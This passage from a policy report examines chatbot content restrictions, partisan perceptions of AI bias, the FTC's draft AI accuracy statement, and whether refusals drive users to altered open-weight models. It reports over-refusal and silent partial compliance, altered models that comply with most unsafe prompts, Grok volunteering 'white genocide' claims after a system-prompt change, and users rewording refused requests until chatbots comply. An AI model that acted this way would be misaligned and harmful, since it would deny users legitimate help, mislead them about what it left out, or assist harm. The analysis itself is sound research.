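| Government restricts extremely violent content | 71 | 56 | about half | 48 |
| Companies restrict extremely violent content | 83 | 65 | 61 | 51 |

The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' support for government restriction of false information fell from 31 points to 15 in two years. In Pew's four surveys since 2018, Democratic support was highest while Biden was president and lowest while Trump was. Republican support fell after Biden took office. People seem more willing to let the government restrict false information when their own party is in power.

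That can't be the whole explanation, because support for restrictions by companies fell too. Among Democrats, support for restricting violent content fell by 18 points for restrictions by companies and 15 points for restrictions by the government. Republicans' support for company restrictions on this content fell by 10 points, although their party had just won the presidency. Americans may have become warier of restrictions in general. Some Democrats may also have lost confidence in the companies because Meta had announced the end of its fact-checking programme shortly before the survey.

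### Do chatbots seem biased to both parties?

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall conducted the largest study of how Americans perceive political slant in chatbots. They asked 24 models 30 political questions, such as whether the United States should keep the death penalty. Then 10,007 Americans compared the answers in pairs without knowing which model had written them, producing 180,126 evaluations (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

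Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies studied, and Democrats saw a milder one in the models of seven. The slant they perceived in OpenAI's models was four times as strong as in Google's, which they rated close to neutral.

The agreement between the parties suggests that people were not simply calling an answer slanted when they disliked it. If they had been, Democrats should have seen a lean to the right.

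The researchers also instructed models to take a neutral stance. The new answers more often acknowledged uncertainty and gave arguments for both sides. Participants, especially Republicans, perceived less slant in these answers. Participants were also more satisfied with them, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round that covered models released by late summer 2025. Participants considered Grok the most left-leaning model, although its owner, Elon Musk, had promised to make it politically neutral. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave much higher quality ratings to answers that seemed unslanted.

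This appears to conflict with Stray and colleagues' finding that people approve slightly more of answers arguing for their own side. The findings may differ because Stray and colleagues had some answers written to argue for one side, whereas Hall relied on participants' perceptions of which answers were slanted. A Democrat who agrees with a one-sided answer may not notice that it is one-sided, and so may consider it both neutral and good.

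### Perceived slant and actual bias

Hall acknowledges that users may see an accurate answer as slanted or an inaccurate one as neutral. This is a smaller problem for the study because its 30 questions were mostly about values, rather than factual matters such as vaccines or election results.

The wording of a test also affects how biased a model appears. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to repeat a Washington Post test that had found a strong left-wing bias. With the newspaper's instructions, the results were similar. Without its 30-word limit, which left little room to present both sides, 62 percent of answers gave only left-leaning arguments. Without any of the special instructions, 34 percent did.

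Users may also get different answers from the ones in such tests because models adapt to the person asking. When a user identifies as a conservative Republican, models' political answers move well to the right. A conservative who complains of bias after a single question may therefore be describing how the model answers users who haven't stated their politics.

Users' perceptions of slant in a model's answers are weaker evidence of how they judge its refusals. The text of a refusal may not favor either party, but users may still suspect bias, particularly if they have heard that the same model helped the other party. Appel and colleagues' results suggest that Republicans would be quicker than Democrats to call a refusal censorship, though participants in that experiment did not judge chatbots.

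A model can also look absurd when it declines to take a side. Hall recalls that in February 2024, Google's Gemini gave no definite answer when asked whether Hitler or Musk's memes had done more harm to society. Hall wants models to present competing views when a question depends on values or the evidence is mixed, and to state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. That is sensible, but partisans can disagree about which approach a question calls for.

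### The federal campaign against "woke AI"

Complaints about left-wing chatbots have shaped federal policy. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. There is a reasonable case for this, since a government can choose what it buys, and a citizen who asks a tax office chatbot for help shouldn't get the developer's politics as well. But companies usually sell the same models to the public, so conditions on government contracts can influence what everyone reads.

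A second order, in December 2025, led to a proposal that reaches beyond government purchases. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, published a draft of its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The public could comment until July 31, and the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal a month later. Even a final version would have limited force, because a policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance, as the law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes.

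According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the FTC reasons that users expect accuracy because AI companies market their models as tools that give the best answer they can. A company that steers a model away from a correct answer without telling users may therefore be deceiving them, which federal law prohibits. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that, in the FTC's view, companies may also break the law by training chatbots to avoid responses that discriminate against particular groups.

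Many restrictions would be unaffected. According to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026), the FTC doesn't object to blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks, and it doesn't treat honest errors as deception. A company could also avoid liability by disclosing its aims clearly enough to change what users expect.

The proposal addresses a real problem, because most users would never find out if a developer trained a model to alter historical facts because the truth seemed unjust. Partial compliance raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Under the FTC's theory, a company would presumably be safer if its model refused openly than if it left something out without telling the user.

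But there is little evidence that companies are doing what the FTC fears. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, invited the public to report concerns about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends", according to the FTC announcement. Complaints alone wouldn't show that subversion has occurred. In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller objects that the FTC hasn't identified a single deceived consumer.

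The research on perceived slant supports the complaint only in part. It shows that many Americans see a left-wing lean in AI models, but not that anyone put it there on purpose. Grok complicates the FTC's case because it can seem the most left-wing model of all even though its owner campaigns against "woke" AI, which suggests that slant can arise without a hidden agenda.

### The free speech objection

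Critics of the FTC's proposal mainly object to the government deciding which political answers are accurate. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that the proposal violates the First Amendment and would intimidate developers into adopting the administration's views. The Future of Free Speech (2026) objects that companies' liability would depend on "ideological objectives" that the FTC hasn't defined.

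Kevin Moriarty, a lawyer who advised a previous FTC chair, reads the proposal more narrowly in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026). He points out that the legal argument concerns what companies claim about their models, not what the models write. A company could sell an openly progressive chatbot as long as it didn't promise a neutral one.

This reading answers part of the objection, but the FTC also holds that companies implicitly promise neutrality by marketing their models as accurate. To enforce that promise, officials would have to decide which answers are ideological and which are merely correct. The free-enterprise legal group WLF (2026) argues that nobody can draw an easily enforceable line between fact and opinion. A disclaimer wouldn't remove the problem, because officials would still decide who needs one. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, considers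 such disclosures compelled speech.

The objection comes from more than one political camp, so it is hard to dismiss as loyalty to the Democrats. The libertarian Cato Institute agrees with the FTC that some state laws threaten free speech, but urges the agency to show restraint. These criticisms don't show what voters think, though Pew's trend suggests that many would judge such a power by who holds it. The FTC had no commissioners from the opposing party when it approved the proposal by two votes to none.

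Moriarty also questions whether Ferguson has applied the same standard to other cases. Ferguson had earlier opposed a federal complaint against Snap over its chatbot, arguing that the complaint conflicted with the First Amendment. That complaint isn't public, so there may be a good explanation for the difference. But state lawsuits from around the same time accused Snap of calling the chatbot safe for children even though it had given a 13-year-old advice about sex with an adult. If the federal complaint was similar, it is odd to argue that the First Amendment rules out that case but allows one about hidden progressive bias.

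Colorado's AI law, the FTC's main example of a harmful state law, is also a poor fit for political chatbots. It originally required measures against algorithmic discrimination, but Colorado has since replaced it with a version that relies on existing civil rights law and covers decisions such as who gets a job, a home or a loan. The civil liberties group ACLU (2026) notes that some uses of AI models are protected speech and others aren't. Scoring a loan application has a much weaker claim to that protection than writing an essay about abortion.

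The federal campaign could make even neutral answers harder to trust. A user who gets a cautious answer about immigration can't tell whether the developer thought it was the best answer or wanted to avoid trouble with the federal government. Chinese users face similar uncertainty about whether a refusal comes from the law or from a company's caution. The two political systems are still very different, because American companies and activists can criticize the policy in public and challenge it in court.

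### Abortion and the fear of state law

State law can affect what people ask a chatbot even if the model never refuses. Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, interviewed 18 people (14 women and four non-binary people) who had used chatbots for information about sexual and reproductive health. Half lived in states that ban abortion.

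Six participants worried about biased answers, and some thought that chatbots might censor information in certain states. One participant in Washington state, where abortion is legal, wondered whether ChatGPT is "not allowed to say certain things in different states". Another in Ohio, where abortion is also legal, said that chatbots usually answer questions about it by telling people to see a healthcare provider, and blamed the law.

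That advice may be ordinary medical caution, but a user who expects censorship can easily take it for a legal restriction. The suspicion is plausible because GPT-4.1 usually refused to repeat Wikipedia's article on abortion, though the cause is unknown.

Participants worried more about surveillance than censorship. Nine feared the government could monitor sensitive conversations. In states with abortion bans, only two participants had asked a chatbot about abortion or said they would, while six avoided it, mainly because of the legal risk. In the other states, five would ask and four wouldn't. A participant in Tennessee advised people in states with bans to assume their data "are going straight to the authorities".

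Like the graduate student in Shanghai who chose ChatGPT for complaints about her university, these users consider which government might read the conversation before they decide what to ask. Some participants in the American study chose not to ask because of what they guessed the law might do. They weren't responding to a refusal or to a rule they had seen a chatbot apply.

Five participants, by contrast, found chatbots more objective than sources such as social media, doctors and friends. One of them, a woman in Alabama, found AI less "politically charged" than YouTube, where people bring their political and religious views to abortion. She was the only one of the 18 participants who disagreed that abortion is health care, while 15 agreed and two were neutral. Kaleva and colleagues therefore can't show whether opponents of abortion have the same fears, or whether they would see a chatbot's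 caution about the subject as a restriction.

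## Do unwelcome restrictions drive users to less safe models?

A content restriction can backfire by driving users to a model with fewer safeguards, where they do more harm than the restriction prevents. For this to happen, users have to notice the restriction, reject it and switch to a less safe model. There is decent evidence that people notice and dislike open refusals, but much less about what they do next.

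Users don't leave because of restrictions they don't notice, so deflection and partial compliance probably drive fewer of them away than open refusals do, at least until someone discovers the restriction. People who dislike a refusal don't necessarily leave either. The Americans in Zheng and colleagues' experiment said they were much less willing to use a chatbot again after a direct refusal, but they didn't have to act on that answer.

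### Do people leave over refusals?

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 active chatbot users in late 2025, recruited mainly through Reddit and professional networks. Of the 170 who described their biggest frustration, 38 complained about made-up facts and 26 about censorship, which included over-refusals and blocked creative writing. Censorship was the second most common complaint, ahead of usage limits and slow answers. ChatGPT and Claude drew a disproportionate share of the censorship complaints.

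Respondents also rated how important nine factors were in their choice of each chatbot. Content policy was the top-rated factor only for Grok, with an average of 3.69 out of 5. Only 26 people rated Grok, and their ratings don't show whether they wanted a stricter or looser policy. They probably wanted a looser one, since Grok models refused almost nothing in the audits by the Oversight Board and The Future of Free Speech. Five of the six people who had switched to Grok as their main chatbot came from ChatGPT, but so did 18 of the 21 who had switched to Gemini. That pattern may reflect ChatGPT's size more than its restrictions.

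Users can also take a refused request to another chatbot they already use, which is easier than switching and is missed by counts of people who switch. Of the respondents who gave complete data, 82 percent used at least two chatbots and 53 percent used at least three. If ChatGPT refuses a request, someone who also uses Grok can try it there and return to ChatGPT for the next task. ChatGPT keeps the user, but its restriction has moved the request to another model instead of stopping it.

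A better test would follow the same users before and after a company tightened its rules. For example, GPT-4.1 became stricter about abortion in September 2025. OpenAI could use its own records to check whether people who had asked about abortion then reduced their use of ChatGPT more than other users did, but it still couldn't see which models, if any, they used instead.

### A better answer or a more permissive model?

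Kireyev and Vitorino come closest to estimating how refusals affect the choice between AI models. They apply a discrete choice model, a standard tool in economics for inferring preferences from choices, to votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). In it, users decide whether to make a safe or a risky request, and they choose the AI model that gives the best response, given that it might refuse. The first decision matters because a restriction can change what people ask as well as which AI model they ask.

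The simplest model of this kind is the logit. It gives each option a score for everything the user likes or dislikes about it. If model A has score a and model B has score b, the chance that a user chooses A is

P(A) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

where exp(a) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power a. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent. If A refuses and the refusal costs it 1 unit, the chance falls to 1 / (1 + 2.718), or about 27 percent. A model whose answers are 1 unit better can absorb that penalty and still win half the time.

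The penalty for a refusal on LMArena seems to be well above 1 unit. Pasch found that ethical refusals won 4 percent of their comparisons with normal answers. That corresponds to a penalty of about 3 units if the models are otherwise equal and ties count as losses. Few models are good enough to overcome this penalty on the request they refuse, but they can make up for it on all the other requests.

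Kireyev and Vitorino find that proprietary models refuse more often than open-source ones but also give better responses and keep larger market shares. Because proprietary models are stricter, lower-quality open-source models can compete for risky requests, which makes the market less concentrated.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a proprietary model is 1 unit better than an open one but loses 2 units on risky requests because it refuses them. Users choose it for 73 percent of safe requests and 27 percent of risky ones. If a tenth of all requests are risky, its overall share is about 68 percent. Dropping the restriction would raise this to 73 percent, so the company loses only about 5 percentage points of the market by keeping it. But with the restriction in place, the open model handles nearly three quarters of the risky requests it was meant to address.

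If a law required every model to refuse the same requests, the open model in this example would lose its advantage and the proprietary model would return to 73 percent. Kireyev and Vitorino warn that uniform rules could concentrate the market in this way and hamper competition. They describe a frontier of policies that trade off market concentration against safety. A uniform rule would also be hard to apply to models that people run on their own computers, so it might make commercial services equally restrictive and leave the least restricted models as the only alternative.

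These market shares come from votes between two answers on the same screen. Outside LMArena, a user who gets a refusal has to think of another model, find it and perhaps pay for it. The simple logit also assumes that people who leave one model switch to the others in proportion to their popularity, in which case most would choose another mainstream chatbot. People who leave because of a refusal are presumably more likely to choose a permissive model than this assumption implies, but the votes don't measure how many would switch to one without safeguards.

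### Which models do people move to?

Usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models, are consistent with Kireyev and Vitorino's account. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, report that closed models handled about 70 percent of roleplay on the service in May 2025 but only 42 percent by late that year, measured by text processed. The category covers interactive stories, games and adult content. Roleplay made up about 52 percent of all use of open-weight models, which had grown to about a third of total use on the service.

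The researchers, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, suggest that open models attract roleplay partly because content filters constrain them less. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Open models can also be cheaper and easier to adapt to a fictional character, and several strong open models came out that year. The figures measure shares of text rather than numbers of users, so closed models could have lost share without losing users.

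Users can also move to an open-weight model without moving to an unsafe one. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found one "uncensored" model among the 529 on OpenRouter in October 2025. Nearly all of the roleplay that shifted must therefore have gone to models that still had their developers' safeguards.

Those safeguards make a large difference. Sokhansanj sent 50 unsafe prompts, on subjects such as fraud and election disinformation, to five ordinary open-weight models and 20 altered to refuse less. The ordinary models complied with 19 percent of the prompts on average and the altered ones with 80 percent. It therefore matters how many people use altered models.

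Nobody knows whether unwelcome restrictions drive users to less safe models. Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories of models altered to be less safe on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. For comparison, a single ordinary model from Alibaba had 38.4 million. One person can download a model many times, and the search terms included "roleplay", so the results may include models that nobody had altered to be less safe.

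The supply of uncensored models has grown quickly. WYSU's NPR story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) separately counted 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 repackaged copies that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. But altering a model became much easier in this period, so the growth doesn't show that users became more frustrated with restrictions.

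Applications built on these models are a better sign of demand, because somebody has to want one enough to make it. 10a Labs found 1,643 of them, and the number of new ones rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. General chatbots made up 37 percent and cybersecurity tools 16 percent. 10a Labs classed a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, though it used a language model to sort them and didn't check the model's accuracy. Some run as bots on the messaging service Telegram, so using an altered model no longer takes technical skill.

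At least some suppliers of altered models reject the legitimacy of the restrictions. A developer of software for altering models told NPR that "there's this very small set of entities that decide what is acceptable". This objection is about who sets the rules, so better explanations for refusals wouldn't answer it. The people who download the models may have other motives. The title of the NPR story describes the models as free and private as well as compliant. Someone who fears that the authorities could read their questions about abortion has reason to want a private model even if no chatbot has ever refused them.

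### Does more harm follow?

The clearest evidence that altered models do harm concerns images. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. But this doesn't show that restrictions caused the harm by driving people away from mainstream services. Someone who wants such images would look for a tool that makes them, regardless of what mainstream services allowed on other subjects, and no company could respond by permitting the images.

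The evidence about text models is mostly anecdotal. WYSU's page describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research a bombing, and a user of a cybercrime forum who recommended altering a model so that it would help with scam calls. It also notes that people have used popular chatbots with safeguards to plan mass violence. Because altered models run on users' own computers, researchers can't compare how often they and chatbots with safeguards contribute to crimes.

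An altered model may also be dangerous in ways that compliance rates don't measure. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, told NPR that some of these models respond with cheerful praise when a user suggests building a bomb, and he worried about the effect on someone with no other social contact. However, a small model may comply with a request for help with an attack but give instructions that don't work.

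### What happened after other restrictions?

Three episodes from outside AI show how people respond when a restriction suddenly blocks something they use. China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts, 2018) found that the block led millions of people to acquire virtual private networks (VPNs), which get around such blocks. The VPNs that restored their access to Instagram also let them reach other blocked sites. Many then joined Twitter and Facebook and began to read banned political pages on Wikipedia.

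An altered model could work as the same kind of gateway. A novelist who switches to one after a chatbot refuses to write a violent scene gets a model that will also help with fraud. Most novelists won't ask for that help, but they will still have lost safeguards they never objected to.

The Chinese students who received a tool for reaching the uncensored internet mostly ignored it, although it would have given them much the same access. Instagram's users may have reacted differently because they lost something they already enjoyed, while the students had never had what the tool offered. If so, a company risks driving more users to other models by removing a popular feature than by launching a model with the restriction already in place.

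The Instagram case also shows that getting around restrictions isn't always harmful. The people who evaded the block could read about their own government, which many would count as a benefit, though they took a legal risk. Altering a model, however, can loosen political restrictions and safeguards against harm together. Sokhansanj found that altered versions of DeepSeek's models complied with 74 percent of the prompts based on Chinese regulations, which cover social stability but also commercial fraud. A Chinese user who only wants to ask about a protest gets a model that will also help with a scam. Such models may be harder to find in China, where the government regulates access to them on ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models.

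American laws that require pornography sites to check visitors' ages are a closer parallel to a rule that only some AI providers follow. Lang and colleagues (2025) studied Google searches in states that passed such laws. Searches for the largest compliant site fell by about half, searches for the largest noncompliant site rose by about half, and searches for VPNs rose by about a quarter. Searches are only a proxy for visits, and two pornography sites are closer substitutes than ChatGPT and a model that users have to install. Still, the study suggests that some users might switch to a permissive AI provider if it ignored a law that the large companies followed.

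Bans on social media communities had a more mixed effect. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) studied two Reddit communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, that moved to their own websites. Both became smaller and less active after the move and attracted fewer newcomers, but posts by the remaining r/The_Donald users showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation. The restriction reduced the number of people exposed to the material but may have made those who moved more extreme.

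Chatbot users would lose less by moving than forum members do, because a model is just as useful if nobody else runs it, while a forum is worth little without its other members. The Reddit results may therefore understate how many people would switch models to get features their chatbot lacks. They may also overstate how much those people would radicalise, since a person alone with a model has no group to impress.

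### Why most users may stay

Many people stay with the same chatbot out of habit. Among the ChatGPT users in Awan and colleagues' survey, those who had started with ChatGPT rated their satisfaction at 4.16 out of 5, compared with 2.82 for those who had used another chatbot first. Users may be loyal to the first tool they learned, or those who have already tried several chatbots may be harder to please.

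The survey also asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25 percent. Forty-four percent said they would keep their plan, 22 percent would downgrade, 20 percent would switch to a competitor and 14 percent would stop using AI tools. A new restriction would probably drive away a smaller share, because a price rise affects every paying customer and many of them will rarely see a refusal. But these are people's predictions of their own behavior, and paying customers may act differently from those on free plans.

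Open models can also be less satisfying to use, which gives users another reason to stay with their current chatbot. Llama, the main American family of open-weight models for several years, had the lowest satisfaction score of the seven chatbots in the survey, at 2.95, and scored below the midpoint for every kind of task. Only 21 people rated it, and Awan and colleagues think the difficulty of setting up an open model explains the score better than the quality of its answers. Users who switched to an open model because of a refusal would face the same difficulty.

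The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared benchmark scores on December 3, 2026. The leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score the best public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using a different measure, the research group Epoch AI put the average gap in early 2026 at four months.

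Three months is a short time to wait for a model that refuses less, but most people would have to give up more than that. The leading open-weight models are too large to run on an ordinary computer. The altered models that Sokhansanj found most commonly had about 8 billion parameters, whereas Ergo has more than a trillion. Anyone who wants a private, unrestricted model therefore usually has to accept a much weaker one. A commercial service that hosted a large altered model would avoid this problem, but its users would lose privacy.

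Some people also choose a model because it is restricted. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey, Americans considered safety measures important when choosing an AI service. Schools and banks have stronger reasons than most individuals to want a chatbot that declines some requests, because they will be held responsible for what it writes. If looser rules drove such customers away, a company could lose users by dropping a restriction as well as by adding one.

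Other users don't care about the restrictions. In Awan and colleagues' survey, DeepSeek's users were as satisfied as ChatGPT's, although DeepSeek refuses many questions about Chinese politics. Presumably few of them wanted to ask such questions. The main reason they gave for choosing DeepSeek was word of mouth.

### How many requests would have to move?

Even if most users stay, a restriction can do more harm than good when the few who leave are the dangerous ones. A calculation with invented numbers shows where the threshold lies. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 harmful answers per 1,000 requests without a restriction and 2 with it, and the model that dissatisfied users move to gives 30. If a share m of all requests moves, the number of harmful answers per 1,000 requests is

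2 × (1 − m) + 30 × m = 2 + 28m

The total reaches 10, the number without the restriction, when m is 8/28, or about 29 percent. If 20 percent of requests move, the total is 7.6 and the restriction still helps. If 40 percent move, the total is 13.2 and the company would have done better without the restriction.

The calculation assumes that requests that move to the alternative are as likely to be harmful as those that stay. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 requests are harmful, and that the restricted chatbot gives a harmful answer to 2 percent of these and the alternative to 30 percent. If 10 percent of users leave and they are typical, they take 10 of the harmful requests with them. The alternative would then give 3 harmful answers and the restricted chatbot an average of 1.8 to the remaining 90 requests, for a total of 4.8.

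But people who want harmful answers get more refusals, so they have more reason to leave. If the 10 percent of users who leave send 30 percent of the harmful requests, the alternative gives 9 harmful answers and the chatbot gives 1.4, for a total of 10.4, which is worse than having no restriction. The restriction starts to do more harm than good when 29 percent of harmful requests move to the alternative, and a much smaller share of users can account for that.

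The percentage of users who would have to leave before the restriction stopped helping also depends on where they go, as the table shows. For the two kinds of open-weight model, the table applies Sokhansanj's compliance rates to the 100 harmful requests.

| Users move to | Harmful answers per 1,000 requests | Threshold if leavers are typical | Threshold if leavers send three times their share of harmful requests |
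|---|---|---|---|
| A fairly strict rival | 5 | never reached | never reached |
| An ordinary open-weight model | 19 | 47% | 16% |
| The alternative in the example | 30 | 29% | 10% |
| An altered open-weight model | 80 | 10% | 3% |

If a restriction drives users to a fairly strict rival, the company loses business, but the restriction still reduces harm. If users go to altered models instead, losing 3 percent of them could cancel the whole benefit. Kireyev and Vitorino's results and the OpenRouter data both suggest that people take some requests to more permissive models, but most of those models probably belong in the second row of the table rather than the last.

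The people who leave could also be less dangerous than average. A restriction that mostly blocks harmless requests will mostly annoy people such as novelists, nurses and security researchers. If those who leave send half as many harmful requests as the average user, the 29 percent threshold rises to 57 percent. Such over-refusal is bad for the people it affects, but it would increase total harm only if very many of them left.

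Only moves that the restriction causes should count towards the threshold. This excludes a fraudster who already used an altered model or who would have switched to save money. Users who reword a refused request until the chatbot complies don't count as moving either, though they raise the figure of 2 harmful answers.

The calculation also treats every harmful answer as equally bad, which may be accurate enough for insults or crude jokes. But when instructions could kill thousands of people, a company should care less about how many answers there are than about whether any of them would work, and a weaker model's answer is less likely to work. A restriction on nerve agents could therefore be worthwhile even if most people who wanted instructions for making one went to an altered model, as long as that model got the chemistry wrong.

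## How can developers restrict models without losing users' acceptance?

Users who accept a restriction have less reason to take their request to a less safe model. A developer can try to earn that acceptance by publishing its rules, telling users when a government has shaped an answer, narrowing its restrictions and correcting mistakes. Hardly anyone has tested these measures on chatbot users, so the case for them rests mostly on argument and on experience with social media.

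### Published rules

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a clear public description of how a model should behave helps people tell whether its behaviour is intended or a mistake. If a model writes a flyer against Charles III but not one against the king of Thailand, a user who can read the rules can point to the rule the model broke instead of only complaining about the answer.

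OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the model should approach questions objectively by default. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't guess which one they want to hear and adopt it. A request for a flyer criticising a king explicitly asks for a perspective, so this default gives the model no reason to refuse.

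OpenAI's Model Spec already allowed users to choose a point of view in March 2026, but GPT-5.2 still refused about a quarter of the Oversight Board's requests for flyers and limericks that month. Another rule may explain some of those refusals, but OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

The version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier contains the clearest commitments on local law. The company promised further transparency when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour, for example because of local laws, and especially when this could affect human rights. It also promised that adapting a model to a country would never override any principle above the lowest level of authority, except to comply with the law. Objectivity ranks above that level, so OpenAI could make ChatGPT less objective in Thailand to comply with Thai law, but not because Thai users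 revere the king.

Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found these commitments unchanged. They cover only the products OpenAI offers directly to consumers. A company that builds its own chatbot on an OpenAI model can restrict it further without telling anyone, and OpenAI trusts that overly restrictive companies will lose customers. That trust may be misplaced, since many users stay out of habit and employees may have to use whatever chatbot their employer bought.

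Anthropic relies less on rules than OpenAI. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions and generally not volunteer its own opinions. It should be open about declining all or part of a task but need not give its reasons. This rules out partial compliance that doesn't tell the user something is missing.

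An appeal to character may help a model in a situation nobody foresaw, but it is harder for users to enforce than a rule. Reasonable people are more likely to disagree about what a fair-minded assistant would do with a flyer against Xi Jinping than about whether a model broke a rule to treat all heads of state alike.

When companies publish their rules, people can also test whether models follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six companies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84 percent on Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models did better on avoiding judgmental refusals and presenting varied political opinions. Both companies have since replaced these models and rewritten their rules. The averages also don't show which company's restrictions are more acceptable, because a company can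 raise its score by setting easier rules.

A published document may not cover everything that steers a model. In 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted after a change to its system prompt, the hidden instructions a company adds to conversations (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi, 2025). OpenAI has promised never to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through such instructions, but outsiders can't easily check this unless the company publishes them.

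Nobody seems to have tested whether publishing rules makes users more willing to accept a refusal. Most users will never read OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company revised in August and October 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Publishing it probably benefits them through the journalists and researchers who do read it. An experiment could show people the same refusal with and without a link to the rule behind it.

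### Telling users whose rule it is

The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when a legal restriction, a company policy, a formal government request or informal government pressure has caused a refusal or influenced an answer. The notice should also name the country and the restriction. If ChatGPT told someone in Bangkok that it was declining to write a flyer because Thai law punishes criticism of the king, the user could direct any objection at the law instead of guessing at OpenAI's politics.

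The Board bases this on its experience with social media. Meta has published evidence that users receive its notices about posts removed at a government's request, but that evidence doesn't show that the notices made people more willing to accept the removals.

The survey of Weibo users links open notices to support for censorship. The Board wants notices so that people can challenge illegitimate restrictions, but a notice can also make a restriction seem more proper. Still, users who accept political censorship after reading an honest notice at least know what they are accepting.

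The Board also wants companies to publish a policy on government demands that conflict with human rights, and to disclose how they respond to such demands. Meta, Google and X already publish figures on government requests to remove content. These reports would be harder to write for AI models, because one request could lead a company to change its training data or a filter, and so affect millions of answers rather than a single post. A useful report would therefore have to include the topic of each request and any change the company made, as well as the number of requests.

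Governments can also apply pressure without invoking a law. The Board once asked Meta to keep a separate count of requests in which a government claimed that a post broke Meta's own rules. An official might similarly ask an AI company to treat protest flyers as a safety risk, and a report limited to legal demands would not include that request.

Companies that guess what a government wants and act on it may never receive a request. A Chinese developer that blocks every question about the leadership, or an American one that softens its answers for fear of the FTC, might have no requests to report. A count of zero requests could therefore come from a company free of government pressure or from one that has given in to it completely.

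The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but the Board has no comparable power over OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek. OpenAI promised transparency about local law nine months before the Board's report. That promise covers part of what the Board wants, but it doesn't commit the company to a notice in each affected answer. It also concerns changes that OpenAI makes on purpose, whereas Suzor suggests in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checks by the companies, rather than deliberate censorship, could explain many of the refusals the Board found.

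### What if the company doesn't know the cause?

A notice explaining why a request was refused is only useful if it is true. If a separate filter blocks a request, the company can record which rule the filter applied and show that to the user. But if the model learned to refuse during training, the company has no such record, and the model's own explanation is unreliable.

A company could train a second model to predict which refusals come from a country's law and notify the affected users, but most of those notices could be false. Suppose the law causes 10 out of 1,000 refusals. The second model correctly flags 9 of them but also flags 5 percent of the other 990, or about 50. About 50 of the 59 users who receive a notice would then be wrongly told that the law caused their refusal, which would probably not increase their trust.

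A more honest option is for developers to report differences in how a model handles similar requests, without claiming to know the cause. Before releasing a model, a company could ask it to write flyers against many leaders and publish how often it refuses for each one. The company might then say that its model refuses more often for the Thai king than for the British one, that no rule requires this, and that the company is trying to correct the difference.

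Such tests would cost little, since the Board's whole study needed fewer than 14,000 answers. They would also help businesses that build on the model. The Board wants developers to give these customers standard documentation of safety measures, because a bank or a newspaper could otherwise pass on a restriction it doesn't know about. The main limitation of the tests is that they find only the patterns somebody thinks to look for.

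### One flyer, two countries

A company can apply one standard everywhere or adapt its rules to each country. Suppose users in Brisbane and Bangkok both ask for a flyer criticising the king of Thailand, who is protected by a lèse-majesté law. The table shows four ways to respond.

| Policy | Brisbane | Bangkok | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everywhere | Refusal | Refusal | Extends Thai law to Australia |
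| Write it everywhere | Flyer | Flyer | Legal danger for the Thai user and the company |
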